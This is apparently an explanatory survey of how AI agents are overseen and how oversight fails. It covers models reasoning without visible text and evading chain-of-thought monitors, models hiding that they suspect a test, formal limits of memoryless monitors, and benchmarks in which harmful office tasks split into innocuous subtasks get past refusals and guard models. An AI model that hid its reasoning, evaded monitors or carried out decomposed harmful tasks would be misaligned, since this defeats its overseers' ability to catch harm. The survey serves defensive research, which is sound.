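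The proposal to check the text between model calls relied on the same limit when it assumed that a single pass is never superintelligent. But that limit can rise. If a new model does in one pass what took the old one 500 tokens, it is faster, but there is no longer any text to check for those steps. The speed argument assumes that both systems produce the same trace, which is not true here. Checks on actions still cover whatever the model does at the end, so this kind of speed mainly harms checks on reasoning.

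### How much a model can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the difficulty level, expressed as a length of time, at which a model solves 50% of competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI reports that the result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An increase of more than eightfold in one generation is alarming, but AISI warned that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, estimates that Astra's general abilities would account for 5 to 9 minutes, so something else would have to explain the rest.

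One possible cause is a change in the model's design. Astra uses recurrent depth, which, as Tech Brew explains, loops the model's internal results back through the network instead of writing out every intermediate step. If a model sends its results through *L* layers *r* times before writing a token, the longest unwritten chain of reasoning grows from about *L* steps to about *r* × *L*. With enough loops, the model would no longer need to write out its reasoning even for very hard problems. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that some safety experts fear the method could bring forward the time when people can no longer follow what agents are thinking.

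Astra is far from that. Pachocki said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Several critics who had feared a much larger change softened their views, though they still worry that competition will push developers to add more loops. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research warned that the natural next step is a model that reasons almost entirely without words.

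OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to models' greater ability. According to Pachocki, models have become much smarter without written reasoning and better at controlling the reasoning they do write. They also increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether ability explains the whole drop, since it was larger than earlier trends suggested. The paper adds that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news, because a company can undo a design choice, but if every more capable model reasons more in private, checks on written reasoning will weaken whatever design the company chooses.

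Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't settle whether it is right. OpenAI has said that it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

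### How well the text matches the computation

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out the calculation that produced the answer. In one test, OpenAI asked the model Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but the model still answered correctly. Checking that text would not have shown how the model reached its answer.

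Such control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer, but in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra still followed instructions of this kind 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In adversarial tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at avoiding detection by monitors that read only its reasoning, though monitors that could see its actions performed much better.

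A model still leaves traces when it works on problems that need written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly while doing an unrelated programming task. A monitor that read everything and was specifically looking for irrelevant mathematics detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

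This is good evidence for the argument that hard problems force reasoning into writing, but a task may need a lot of written reasoning without needing any that looks suspicious. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the text to a notebook that the secret police will read. A plotter would leave out any mention of revolution but could still usefully write down the train timetable. Similarly, the office agent could write out a long, ordinary salary calculation without writing down the short thought about where to send the result. The mathematics test can't rule this out, because there the monitor was looking for the calculation itself.

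The reasoning also has to be readable and reach the checker. AISI found most of Astra's raw reasoning understandable, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. There were early signs that it becomes harder to read later in long tasks. Customers see only summaries of the reasoning, and in AISI's tests up to 80% of those were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The missing summaries seem fixable, but until OpenAI fixes them, an outside check on reasoning may have nothing to read for most of a long task.

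### Reading the network's internal activity

If a model's reasoning moves out of the text, a check could try to read it from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another. Linear probes already read activations, but each one detects only a feature that its designer chose in advance, such as whether a conversation concerns a forbidden topic.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more open-ended method at Anthropic. They train one copy of the model they want to study to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation match the original. If the match is good, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

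The researchers used this method in a safety audit before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a check on written reasoning would miss. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators given these descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a model that its makers had deliberately trained to behave badly.

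The main weakness is that training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, without directly requiring them to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training across three Claude models. That is encouraging, but a description that is informative overall can still be wrong about the one detail a safety check needs.

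Lindsey describes a broader change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is one of the more promising parts. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

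The compute required would be another obstacle to using them on every step. The model that writes the descriptions is as large as the one it examines, so a description of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes. Translating one activation for every token an agent produces would multiply the compute needed to run the agent about a hundredfold. A probe that uses little compute could choose which activations to translate, but any thoughts the probe missed would then go untranslated.

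## Why steps that each pass can add up to harm

A check that could read all of a model's internal activity might still judge it one step at a time. Even if it judged every step correctly, the rule the operator wants to enforce would determine whether a sequence of passed steps was harmless. Computer scientists worked out which rules can be broken by a sequence of steps that each pass long before anyone had to supervise a language model, mostly while studying operating systems and databases.

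### When single steps are enough

Write *A* for the set of steps that a memoryless check passes. It then passes every trace made entirely of steps from *A*, in any order and with any number of repeats. It keeps out all harm only if every one of those traces is permissible. If the operator also wants all permissible work to go ahead, *A* has to contain every step that occurs in some permissible trace. A memoryless check can therefore do the whole job only if the rule meets this condition:

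*Every trace made of steps that occur in permissible traces is itself permissible.*

Some rules can be checked one step at a time. For example, a trace breaks the rule "never delete a customer record" exactly when one of its steps does, so the check doesn't need information about earlier steps.

The payroll rule, which forbids the office agent to send payroll data outside the firm, doesn't meet this condition. A simpler and stricter version of the rule is "no outside email after opening the payroll file". Both steps occur in permissible traces. For example, the agent may open the file and then reply to a manager, or it may email an outsider to order printer paper. But a trace in which the agent opens the file and later emails an outsider breaks the rule.

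A memoryless check can treat these two steps in only four ways. It can pass both, which allows the forbidden trace, or it can block all outside email, access to the payroll file, or both. None of these options enforces the rule while letting the agent do its job, and a more accurate check would have the same four options.

Reading the text of the email doesn't solve this, because an unlabelled figure may be a salary or a price for a customer. The check would have to pass the same words in one trace and fail them in another, which is impossible if it uses only the words. Adding a second memoryless check doesn't help either, because the two together pass only the steps that both pass, which makes them equivalent to a single memoryless check.

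### A monitor with one bit of memory

Enforcing the stricter rule takes very little memory. The monitor only needs to record whether the agent has opened the payroll file yet, so it needs two states:

| State | Agent opens the payroll file | Agent emails outside the firm | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not opened | Pass, and switch to "Opened" | Pass | Pass |
| Opened | Pass | Halt | Pass |

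If the agent orders paper, opens the file, answers a manager and then writes to a recruiter, the monitor passes the first three steps and halts the run at the fourth. If the agent writes to the recruiter first, the monitor passes that email, because the agent has no payroll data to send yet.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost exactly this monitor as an example, with the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. He warned that the monitor works only if its designer has identified every way of reading and sending, including some deep inside the system. An office agent might also get information out through a calendar invitation or a shared document. Or it might copy a salary into a note and send the note in a later run, when the monitor is back in its first state, without reopening the payroll file.

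The stricter rule also blocks harmless work. An agent that opens the payroll file can't order printer paper for the rest of the run. Designers accept this because the rule they want, that no payroll data gets out, is much harder to enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before it happens and can only let the run continue or stop it. This describes firewalls and the protective core of an operating system as well as a blocking check on an AI agent. The monitor may remember everything so far, but it has no information about the future or about other ways the run could have gone. Schneider showed that any rule it can enforce has three features:

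1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. If a run breaks the rule, it does so after some finite number of steps.

Rules with these features are called safety properties. The term is narrower than everyday safety and means that some definite bad thing never happens. One example is "No outside email after opening the payroll file," where the bad thing is the email.

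A monitor can never declare the rule "The agent must eventually delete every copy it makes of the payroll data" broken, because the agent might still delete a remaining copy later, so the rule is not a safety property. Adding a deadline of 20 steps makes it one, and the monitor can then keep the agent from breaking it by halting the run at step 19. This keeps the rule formally intact but leaves the copy in place, so halting is a poor remedy when the harm comes from something the agent has left undone.

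Such a monitor can't even enforce all safety properties. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. The monitor can enforce a limit on the number of *steps*. Basin (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. For example, an office agent's monitor can stop outgoing email but can only observe incoming email.

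The theory also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor can stop the next step. An after-the-fact check doesn't meet the second assumption.

According to the theory, a blocking monitor with memory can enforce a large class of rules that defeat memoryless checks, at least if someone can write the rule down precisely. The theory doesn't establish how accurately a language model can apply a vaguer rule, such as "don't help anyone steal", to a long trace.

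### How much a monitor has to remember

Many designs fall between a memoryless check and one that keeps a full record of the trace. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by the information they keep. Memoryless monitors rank lowest, those that keep the *set* of past events but not their order rank higher, and those that keep everything rank highest. Fong proved that each level can enforce rules that the one below it can't.

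The payroll monitor needs only the set of past events, and only one member of that set. The set is not enough when an agent must pay two suppliers in the order their invoices arrive. Once both invoices are in, a monitor that keeps only the set has no record of which came first, so it must either allow either supplier to be paid first or block both payments. Fong's proof uses the same pattern with four abstract events.

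This ranking depends on what counts as an event. If every event includes its position in the trace, the set of events also determines their order, and the weaker monitor can do everything the stronger one can. Similarly, a check on an AI agent can enforce the payroll rule without any memory of its own if it receives each email with a reliable label such as "contains data from the payroll file", because another part of the system has kept track of where the data came from. The hard part is then keeping the label accurate when the agent paraphrases, rounds or adds up the data.

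An older case comes from finance, where a rule called the Chinese Wall bars a consultant who has seen one company's secrets from advising its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) defines this rule mathematically. Its example has three clients, a bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any client's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open the bank's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, A's would be off limits instead.

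No fixed list of permissions can reproduce this. A list that lets the analyst open either oil company's files also lets the analyst open both, and a list that names only one takes away the analyst's choice. Brewer and Nash made this point against the leading military security model of the time, which gave each person a clearance in advance. Their system keeps a table of who has opened what. Fong showed that the set of past accesses is enough to enforce the policy, so the order of accesses doesn't matter here either.

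Under the Chinese Wall, a monitor must also keep one record per analyst, covering every program the analyst uses. Brewer and Nash warn that if each program had a separate record, an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and the competitor's in another. They also describe a leak between two people. The first may see Oil Company A and the bank, and the second may see Oil Company B and the bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, the second can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file.

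Their remedy is to let people write to a client's files only if they can't read confidential information about any other client. This stops the leak, but it also bars the first analyst, who has access to both clients, from writing to the bank's files.

### Rules that no single trace can break

All of the monitors so far judge one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies rules that no such monitor can enforce, however much memory it has. These rules, called hyperproperties, classify whole sets of runs as good or bad rather than single runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which others are in the set.

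One of their examples is a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never release all *k* shares across all its runs. Suppose the office agent knows the three numbers that open a safe and emails a different one in each of three runs. A sequence monitor that starts afresh each run finds only one number in each trace, which isn't enough to open the safe, so it doesn't detect that all three have been released.

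Clarkson and Schneider proved that a rule of this type becomes an ordinary safety property if the monitor watches *k* runs side by side as if they were a single run. For the safe, a monitor that reads all three runs together can block the third number. But the designer has to know *k*. No fixed number of runs is enough to enforce a rule that the system must never release all the shares of *any* secret, however many it has.

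Other hyperproperties concern runs that never took place. Suppose the agent invites a recruiter to a meeting at nine if the director earns more than 100,000, and at ten otherwise. The invitation contains no payroll data, and the trace looks the same as that of an agent that picked nine o'clock because the room was free. The invitation is still a leak, because the agent would have written "ten" if the payroll file had shown a salary of 100,000 or less. A tester could detect this by running the agent with different salaries in the file and comparing what it sends outside. Since language models choose their words partly at random, the tester would need many runs with each salary.

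*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages developed since then for writing such rules, along with algorithms for checking and monitoring them. These rules include requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness. Much of what people want from a trustworthy assistant concerns how its behaviour would vary with its circumstances.

Blocking more can also make a system less safe when the requirement is a hyperproperty. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing runs never creates a violation. Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to confirm guesses at the director's salary, and a check blocks the reply only when the guess is right. The missing reply then reveals the salary. Clarkson and Schneider give a simpler example, in which a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. As long as all three outputs remain possible, the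 output needn't depend on the secret. If a check removes the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1, the system always reveals the secret.

### Two totals and a salary

Harm can also come entirely from combining answers. Suppose a firm with ten employees lets managers ask for pay totals but not for individual salaries. A manager asks for the total pay of all ten and gets 600,000, then asks for the total for everyone except the director and gets 540,000. Both questions pass because each asks for a total over a large group, but the manager can subtract the second total from the first to get the director's salary, 60,000.

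Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, use the same subtraction to find the salary of the only woman among a department's professors. Census offices and hospitals faced the same problem because they wanted to publish statistics about groups without exposing anyone in them. The paper classifies defences partly by whether they take earlier questions into account. Memoryless controls check only the current question, audit-based controls keep a record of earlier ones, and a priori controls fix in advance a set of answers that are safe to release together.

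The obvious memoryless control is a limit on group size. As the example shows, the database has to refuse very large groups as well as very small ones. With ten employees, it might answer only questions about groups of three to seven. The manager can then ask for the total salary of the director and five colleagues, and for that of the five colleagues alone. Both groups are within the limits, and the difference is again the director's salary. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that people can almost always get round a size rule by padding small groups like this.

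The same arithmetic can be harder to notice when the questions are more complicated. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes nine political donors and a database that reveals only the total given by groups of three, such as the three from the steel industry or the three Republicans. Anyone who has all twelve totals it releases can work out what each donor gave. The paper concludes that whether to answer a question has to depend on what the user has already learned.

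One way of using that history is to refuse any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. If each question covers exactly *k* people, no two questions share more than *r* people, and the user already knows *l* of the values, then Dobkin and colleagues proved that finding a new value takes at least

1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r* questions.

When groups have ten people and any two groups share at most one person, a user who knows nothing in advance needs at least ten questions. The paper also gives a method that succeeds with 19, provided the database has at least 91 people. So the limit on overlap makes the task longer but doesn't prevent it unless the database also caps the number of questions. Denning and Schlorer dismiss the limit as impractical because a database that has released the total for everyone could then release almost nothing else.

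A better method, which Denning and Schlorer call the audit expert, tracks exactly what the answers imply. It writes each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person the question covers. The question about all ten employees is a row of ten ones, and the question about nine has a zero in the director's place. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single one in the director's place, so the second answer would reveal the director's pay, and the method blocks it. This decision depends only on whom the questions cover, not on anyone's pay, so the refusal itself reveals nothing.

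The audit expert never needs more than *N* − 1 rows for *N* people, because it can drop any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. But it detects only exact disclosure of one person's value, so it would allow answers showing that the director earns between 59,000 and 61,000. The order of questions also matters, because the database answers whichever total the manager asks for first and refuses the other. The method works because sums follow simple algebra, and nobody has a comparable account of everything that follows from a few paragraphs of English.

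### Adding up small leaks

A database can add random errors to its answers instead of refusing questions. If the error in each total is typically 20,000, the subtraction gives the director's salary with an error of about 28,000, which makes the estimate almost useless. But if the errors are new each time and the manager asks both questions 100 times, averaging the answers reduces the error to about 2,800. The database can prevent this by always giving the same reply to the same question, but that doesn't stop the manager from asking a series of slightly different questions.

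Differential privacy, a method from 2006, measures this loss. An answer satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If the database draws its errors independently, the factors multiply, so *k* answers have a combined limit of *e*^(*k*ε). At ε = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 1.11 for one answer and about 148 for fifty. A database needs some memory to enforce an overall limit, but a counter that stops it after a set number of answers is enough.

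Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, apply this reasoning to language models. Safety tests usually ask whether a model has produced a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues ask how much closer its answers bring a user to forbidden knowledge, even if every answer is acceptable. For a question with one harmful answer, let *p* be the probability that the user gives to that answer beforehand and *q* the probability afterward. The leakage is then

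*q* × log(*q* / *p*).

The logarithm measures how much the user's confidence has grown, and the factor *q* gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02 (using natural logarithms). Growing confidence in a harmless answer does not count as leakage, even if that answer is wrong.

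Now suppose that a filter keeps the expected leakage of each answer below ε, whatever the user asks. The user can open a new conversation for every question, so the filter can't rely on seeing the earlier ones. For *k* answers, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

expected total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the answers depend on one another. In the best case *D* is zero and the leaks simply add up. A filter that allows 0.02 per answer then guarantees at most 2 after 100 answers, which no longer rules out a user going from 10% to 90%. This is a ceiling and not a forecast, and most sets of 100 questions would leak far less.

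The salary example shows why *D* matters. If salaries are unrelated, the total for nine employees reveals nothing about the director's pay, and the total for all ten reveals only a little. Nearly all of the leakage comes from subtracting one total from the other, which cancels the nine salaries they share. A strict limit on each answer therefore gives little protection if *D* is large, and working out *D* requires considering the answers together. An operator could instead require the limit to hold even for a user who already knows the other nine salaries. That would protect the director, but it would rule out releasing the exact total for all ten even once.

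Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of information for honest users is unavoidable. The information an honest user can get from an answer is at most ε plus two other amounts: how much of the user's question would still be open to somebody who already knew the harmful answer, and how much the reply reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question. An honest user who wants to know the number of employees loses little, because knowing the director's salary wouldn't settle that. A finance manager who needs the director's salary for a budget wants exactly what the recruiter wants, so a filter that gives the recruiter almost nothing must give the manager almost nothing too.

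The result assumes that the filter treats everybody alike. A firm that can verify who is asking may answer the manager and refuse the recruiter, so an office system could lose much less usefulness than a public chatbot. To apply the criterion, someone also has to list the harmful questions and estimate what users already believe. That is feasible for multiple-choice tests, and Glukhov and colleagues used 744 such questions on hazardous subjects, all of which safety filters would block if a user asked them directly. Smaller models still learned something about the answers from larger models' replies that had passed the filters. For open-ended work, the criterion is more useful for seeing what per-answer filters miss than as something to compute.

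### Splitting cash deposits

American banking law has had to address the same problem in people. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 to the government, according to Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. Such deposits are legal. If the threshold applied to each deposit separately, it would be a memoryless check, and anyone could avoid the report by splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones.

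The first answer was to add deposits up. Federal rules require a bank to treat cash deposits on the same business day as one if it knows they were made by or for the same customer. Three deposits of $4,000 on a Monday then count as $12,000, and the bank files a report. In effect, the bank runs a monitor that keeps one total per customer and resets it every night.

Spreading the deposits over three days or three banks defeats that monitor. One case in The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324* involves three banks, none of which has anything to report. In another, a man owed $12,000 in cash for remodelling work asks for three payments of $4,000 over three days to avoid filing the report that businesses must file on large cash payments. A longer window or a shared database would catch more of these cases but would also flag more people with ordinary reasons for handling cash.

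The second answer was to outlaw the plan itself. The statute, in govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers people who cause a bank to miss a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. It applies even if each deposit is legal on its own and no bank's running total crosses the threshold. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the deposits are part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

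An offence defined by purpose can cover people who split deposits to stay under a threshold, but it is difficult to apply from the deposits alone. A café that takes in $4,000 a day and banks it every evening produces the same record over three days as someone splitting $12,000 into three deposits. A court needs other evidence, such as a message or a witness, to tell them apart, and it can take months to weigh that evidence after the money has moved. A blocking check on an AI agent has to produce a result before the next step. It may have an advantage over the bank, though, because the agent sometimes writes down its purpose.

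## How often agents carry out harmful tasks once they are split

The theory shows that a harmful task can consist entirely of steps that each pass a check, but it doesn't show how often a real AI agent would carry one out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced a benchmark called DecompBench to measure this. Seven agents received the same 253 harmful office tasks, once as a single request and once as a series of smaller ones. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones.

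### How DecompBench works

Kothamasu and colleagues wanted tasks that meet four conditions:

1. The whole task is harmful in itself.
2. It needs several steps that depend on one another, so no single action completes it.
3. Each subtask is harmless when read alone, and completing all of them completes the whole task.
4. The whole task is too hard for a weak model that never refuses.

Emailing the director's salary to a recruiter would meet the first three criteria. The fourth is there because someone who could give the whole job to an unrestricted model would have no reason to split it.

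Other researchers had taken harmful tasks from older benchmarks and split them afterward, but some tasks can't be split without leaving the harm visible in one of the pieces. DecompBench instead builds its tasks from separate steps from the start. Kothamasu and colleagues listed 335 single actions that are possible in a simulated office, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 templates by hand. Each template is a graph of abstract steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on the results of others. A harmless template might include steps for fetching sales figures, converting them to another format and sending a summary to a manager. Software then filled the templates with particular actions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote up each filled template as a request, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

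GPT-4o also split the tasks. For each one, it received the harmful request and a description of the office, roughly what an attacker would have, and produced three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six.

In the split runs, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the agent the subtasks one at a time and cleared the conversation before each. This imitates someone who opens a new account for every subtask. Only changes to the office's files and databases carry over. The agent is then much like a memoryless check on its own work, because it can read the files that a subtask mentions but has no record of having created them.

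A task counts as completed only if it passes all its checkpoints, such as a check that a certain row has appeared in a database. Fixed rules decide about three quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helps judge the rest. One researcher reviewed 150 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 91%. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its subtasks.

### What the agents did

| Agent | Whole tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks refused | Split tasks completed |
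|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small model that anyone can download, and it rarely refused even the whole tasks. Splitting still doubled the share it completed. Fewer refusals explain some of the increase, but completion also rose from about 21% to 33% among the tasks it didn't refuse. The two groups of tasks aren't identical, so this is only suggestive, but splitting seems to make a task easier as well as less conspicuous.

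To test the fourth condition, Kothamasu and colleagues ran a control using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. It refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them, and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints. Removing refusals from a weak model was therefore not enough for it to complete the tasks. However, the control attempted only whole tasks, and it might have done better with one small subtask at a time. A stronger model without refusals would also have been a harder comparison.

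When agents failed to complete split tasks, it was usually because they lacked the skill. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried but made a mistake, such as sending a database a malformed command or losing track of a value from an earlier subtask. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failed attempts, the first mistake came in the last third of the subtasks, after the agent had done much of the work.

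It is worrying to rely on agents failing through lack of skill, because developers are working hard to make them more capable. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks and refused 14.6%. If it became skilled enough to finish every task it attempted and still refused 14.6%, it would complete about 85%.

The most capable agents haven't followed that pattern so far. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their smaller relatives, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and refused more than twice as many. Refusals explain only part of the gap, and after reading through runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking. Their scoring counts any failure to complete a task without an explicit refusal as a failure of skill, so an agent that became suspicious and stopped without saying why would be scored the same as one that got confused.

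Kothamasu and colleagues ran the four larger models, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, only once each. With 253 tasks, chance could move a completion rate of around 45% by about six points either way. Chance could therefore explain the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not a rise from zero to over 40%. They ran the three smaller models three times each, and completion rates on split tasks varied little between runs.

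The artificial setting is a bigger limitation. Nearly half the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, all of them are in English, and Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that the office may not reflect everything real attackers do or face. The whole-task requests also state a harmful aim openly, which a sensible attacker would avoid. Refusals would probably fall less if the split tasks were compared with a whole-task request that was already somewhat disguised. The completion rates for split tasks are more useful because they don't depend on that comparison.

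### What a guard model would catch

An operator could screen requests to the agent with a guard model, a small language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A guard model that reads each request by itself is a memoryless check. Kothamasu and colleagues gave three guard models all 1,522 subtasks, without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a sample of 150 subtasks, a human annotator agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time, so the guards mostly did not miss anything a person would have spotted in the same text.

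A guard needs to flag only one subtask to interrupt the whole task. If each of six subtasks passes with probability 0.97, and the verdicts are independent, the probability that all six pass is

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

So the guard would flag something in about 17% of the tasks and nothing in the other 83%.

Flags on subtasks from the same task are probably not independent, because those subtasks share a subject and often the same files and names. Whatever makes one look suspicious may well make the next look suspicious too, so the flags would bunch together in a few tasks. Three per cent of 1,522 subtasks is about 46 flags. If no task had more than one flag, 46 of the 253 tasks would be flagged and 82% would not. If the flags were packed into as few tasks as possible, they would fill about eight tasks of average length and leave 97% unflagged. The figure of 83% is therefore close to the lowest possible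 value, and the guard would probably miss more tasks than that.

Adding guards would help somewhat. If the three never flagged the same subtask, together they would flag about 9% of subtasks, and a six-part task would get past all three about 56% of the time, again assuming independence between subtasks. Real guards flag some of the same subtasks, so the benefit would be smaller.

How often a guard flags ordinary work also matters. A guard that flagged 3% of all office requests would give the same result on these subtasks without distinguishing them from ordinary work. Making it stricter would then mostly produce false alarms, since an auditor and a thief can make the same request to read a table.

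The agents' own refusals follow a similar pattern. If an agent's decisions on each subtask are independent, an agent that refuses 16.6% of six-part tasks refuses only about 3% of the individual subtasks, and one that refuses 5.5% of tasks refuses about 1% of subtasks.

### Agents that can see the earlier requests

DecompBench clears the conversation, so it can't show whether an agent would notice the pattern if it could look back. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could. They took 365 harmful tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each into a conversation of two to seven requests, averaging 3.2. Six models then worked through the original and split versions using tools such as a web browser, a database and a command line.

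The share of tasks completed rose by 16 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from 45% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, about 9 points, but reached 89%. A monitor with memory can in principle enforce many rules that a memoryless one can't, but these agents could see the earlier requests and often failed to connect them.

Only 30% of the conversations are decompositions in the usual sense. The others keep the harmful task whole and put a layer of indirection between it and the request. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods worked about equally well, at 69% and 73%, a difference within the margin of error.

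The increase is much smaller than in DecompBench, and the choice of tasks seems to explain much of the difference. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the tasks from Li and colleagues, it refused 46% of the whole tasks, about half its rate on DecompBench, and completed 33%. Splitting raised completion to 49%, compared with a rise from zero to 68% on DecompBench. The effect of splitting therefore depends on how obviously harmful the whole task is, how cleanly it can be divided, and how difficult it is before splitting.

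The two benchmarks also differ on whether splitting a harmful task into more pieces makes agents more likely to complete it. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend, but their longer sequences come from different tasks than their shorter ones. Li and colleagues ran a better test by varying the length on the same 70 tasks, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 14% to 59% when the conversation had ten requests. Putting simple, unrelated jobs between the original requests also raised the rate, though by less, so some of the effect may come from long conversations in general.

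Both benchmarks rely mainly on a language model to split the tasks, and a determined person might do this better or worse. Li and colleagues asked four professional testers, who hadn't seen the model's splits, to split 25 tasks each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39% of these tasks when they were given whole and 93% when they were split. On a separate sample of 100 tasks split by a model, the rates were 44% and 88%. The samples contain different tasks, so the human splits weren't necessarily better, but there is no sign here that model-written splits exaggerate how often agents complete harmful tasks.

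*Helpful to a Fault* uses an automated attacker that adapts its follow-up requests to the agent's responses instead of taking them from a fixed list. Agents completed substantially more illicit tasks this way than from a single prompt.

### A defence based on practice runs

Li and colleagues also propose a defence called ToolShield, which works without retraining the model. Before an agent starts using a new tool, it reads the documentation and invents ways someone could misuse the tool, in a single request or over several. It tries these out in a sandbox, looks at what happened and writes down short lessons. The lessons go into its prompt whenever it uses that tool.

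ToolShield reduced completion of the harmful multi-request tasks by an average of 30 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate fell from 72% to 22%, and on the tasks split by human testers it fell from 93% to 18%. The agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed ten harmless tasks designed to resemble the forbidden ones. Ten is a small sample, but an agent that had just become more likely to refuse any task would probably have refused some of them.

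A comparison of guards on 100 of the split tasks is more relevant to per-step checks. LlamaFirewall, a published set of guards on prompts and on execution, lowered completion by only about 3 points. A guard that read the whole trace before each action lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 88% to 16%, about as far as ToolShield did, and the two together lowered it to 7%. The guards also differ in other ways, so reading the whole trace may not explain the entire gap.

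ToolShield would probably help less in the DecompBench setting. An agent can learn from its lessons which combinations of actions to watch for, but an agent that starts each subtask with an empty conversation sees only one part of the combination. Brown and colleagues propose keeping a record of each user's recent requests, which addresses that problem more directly.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

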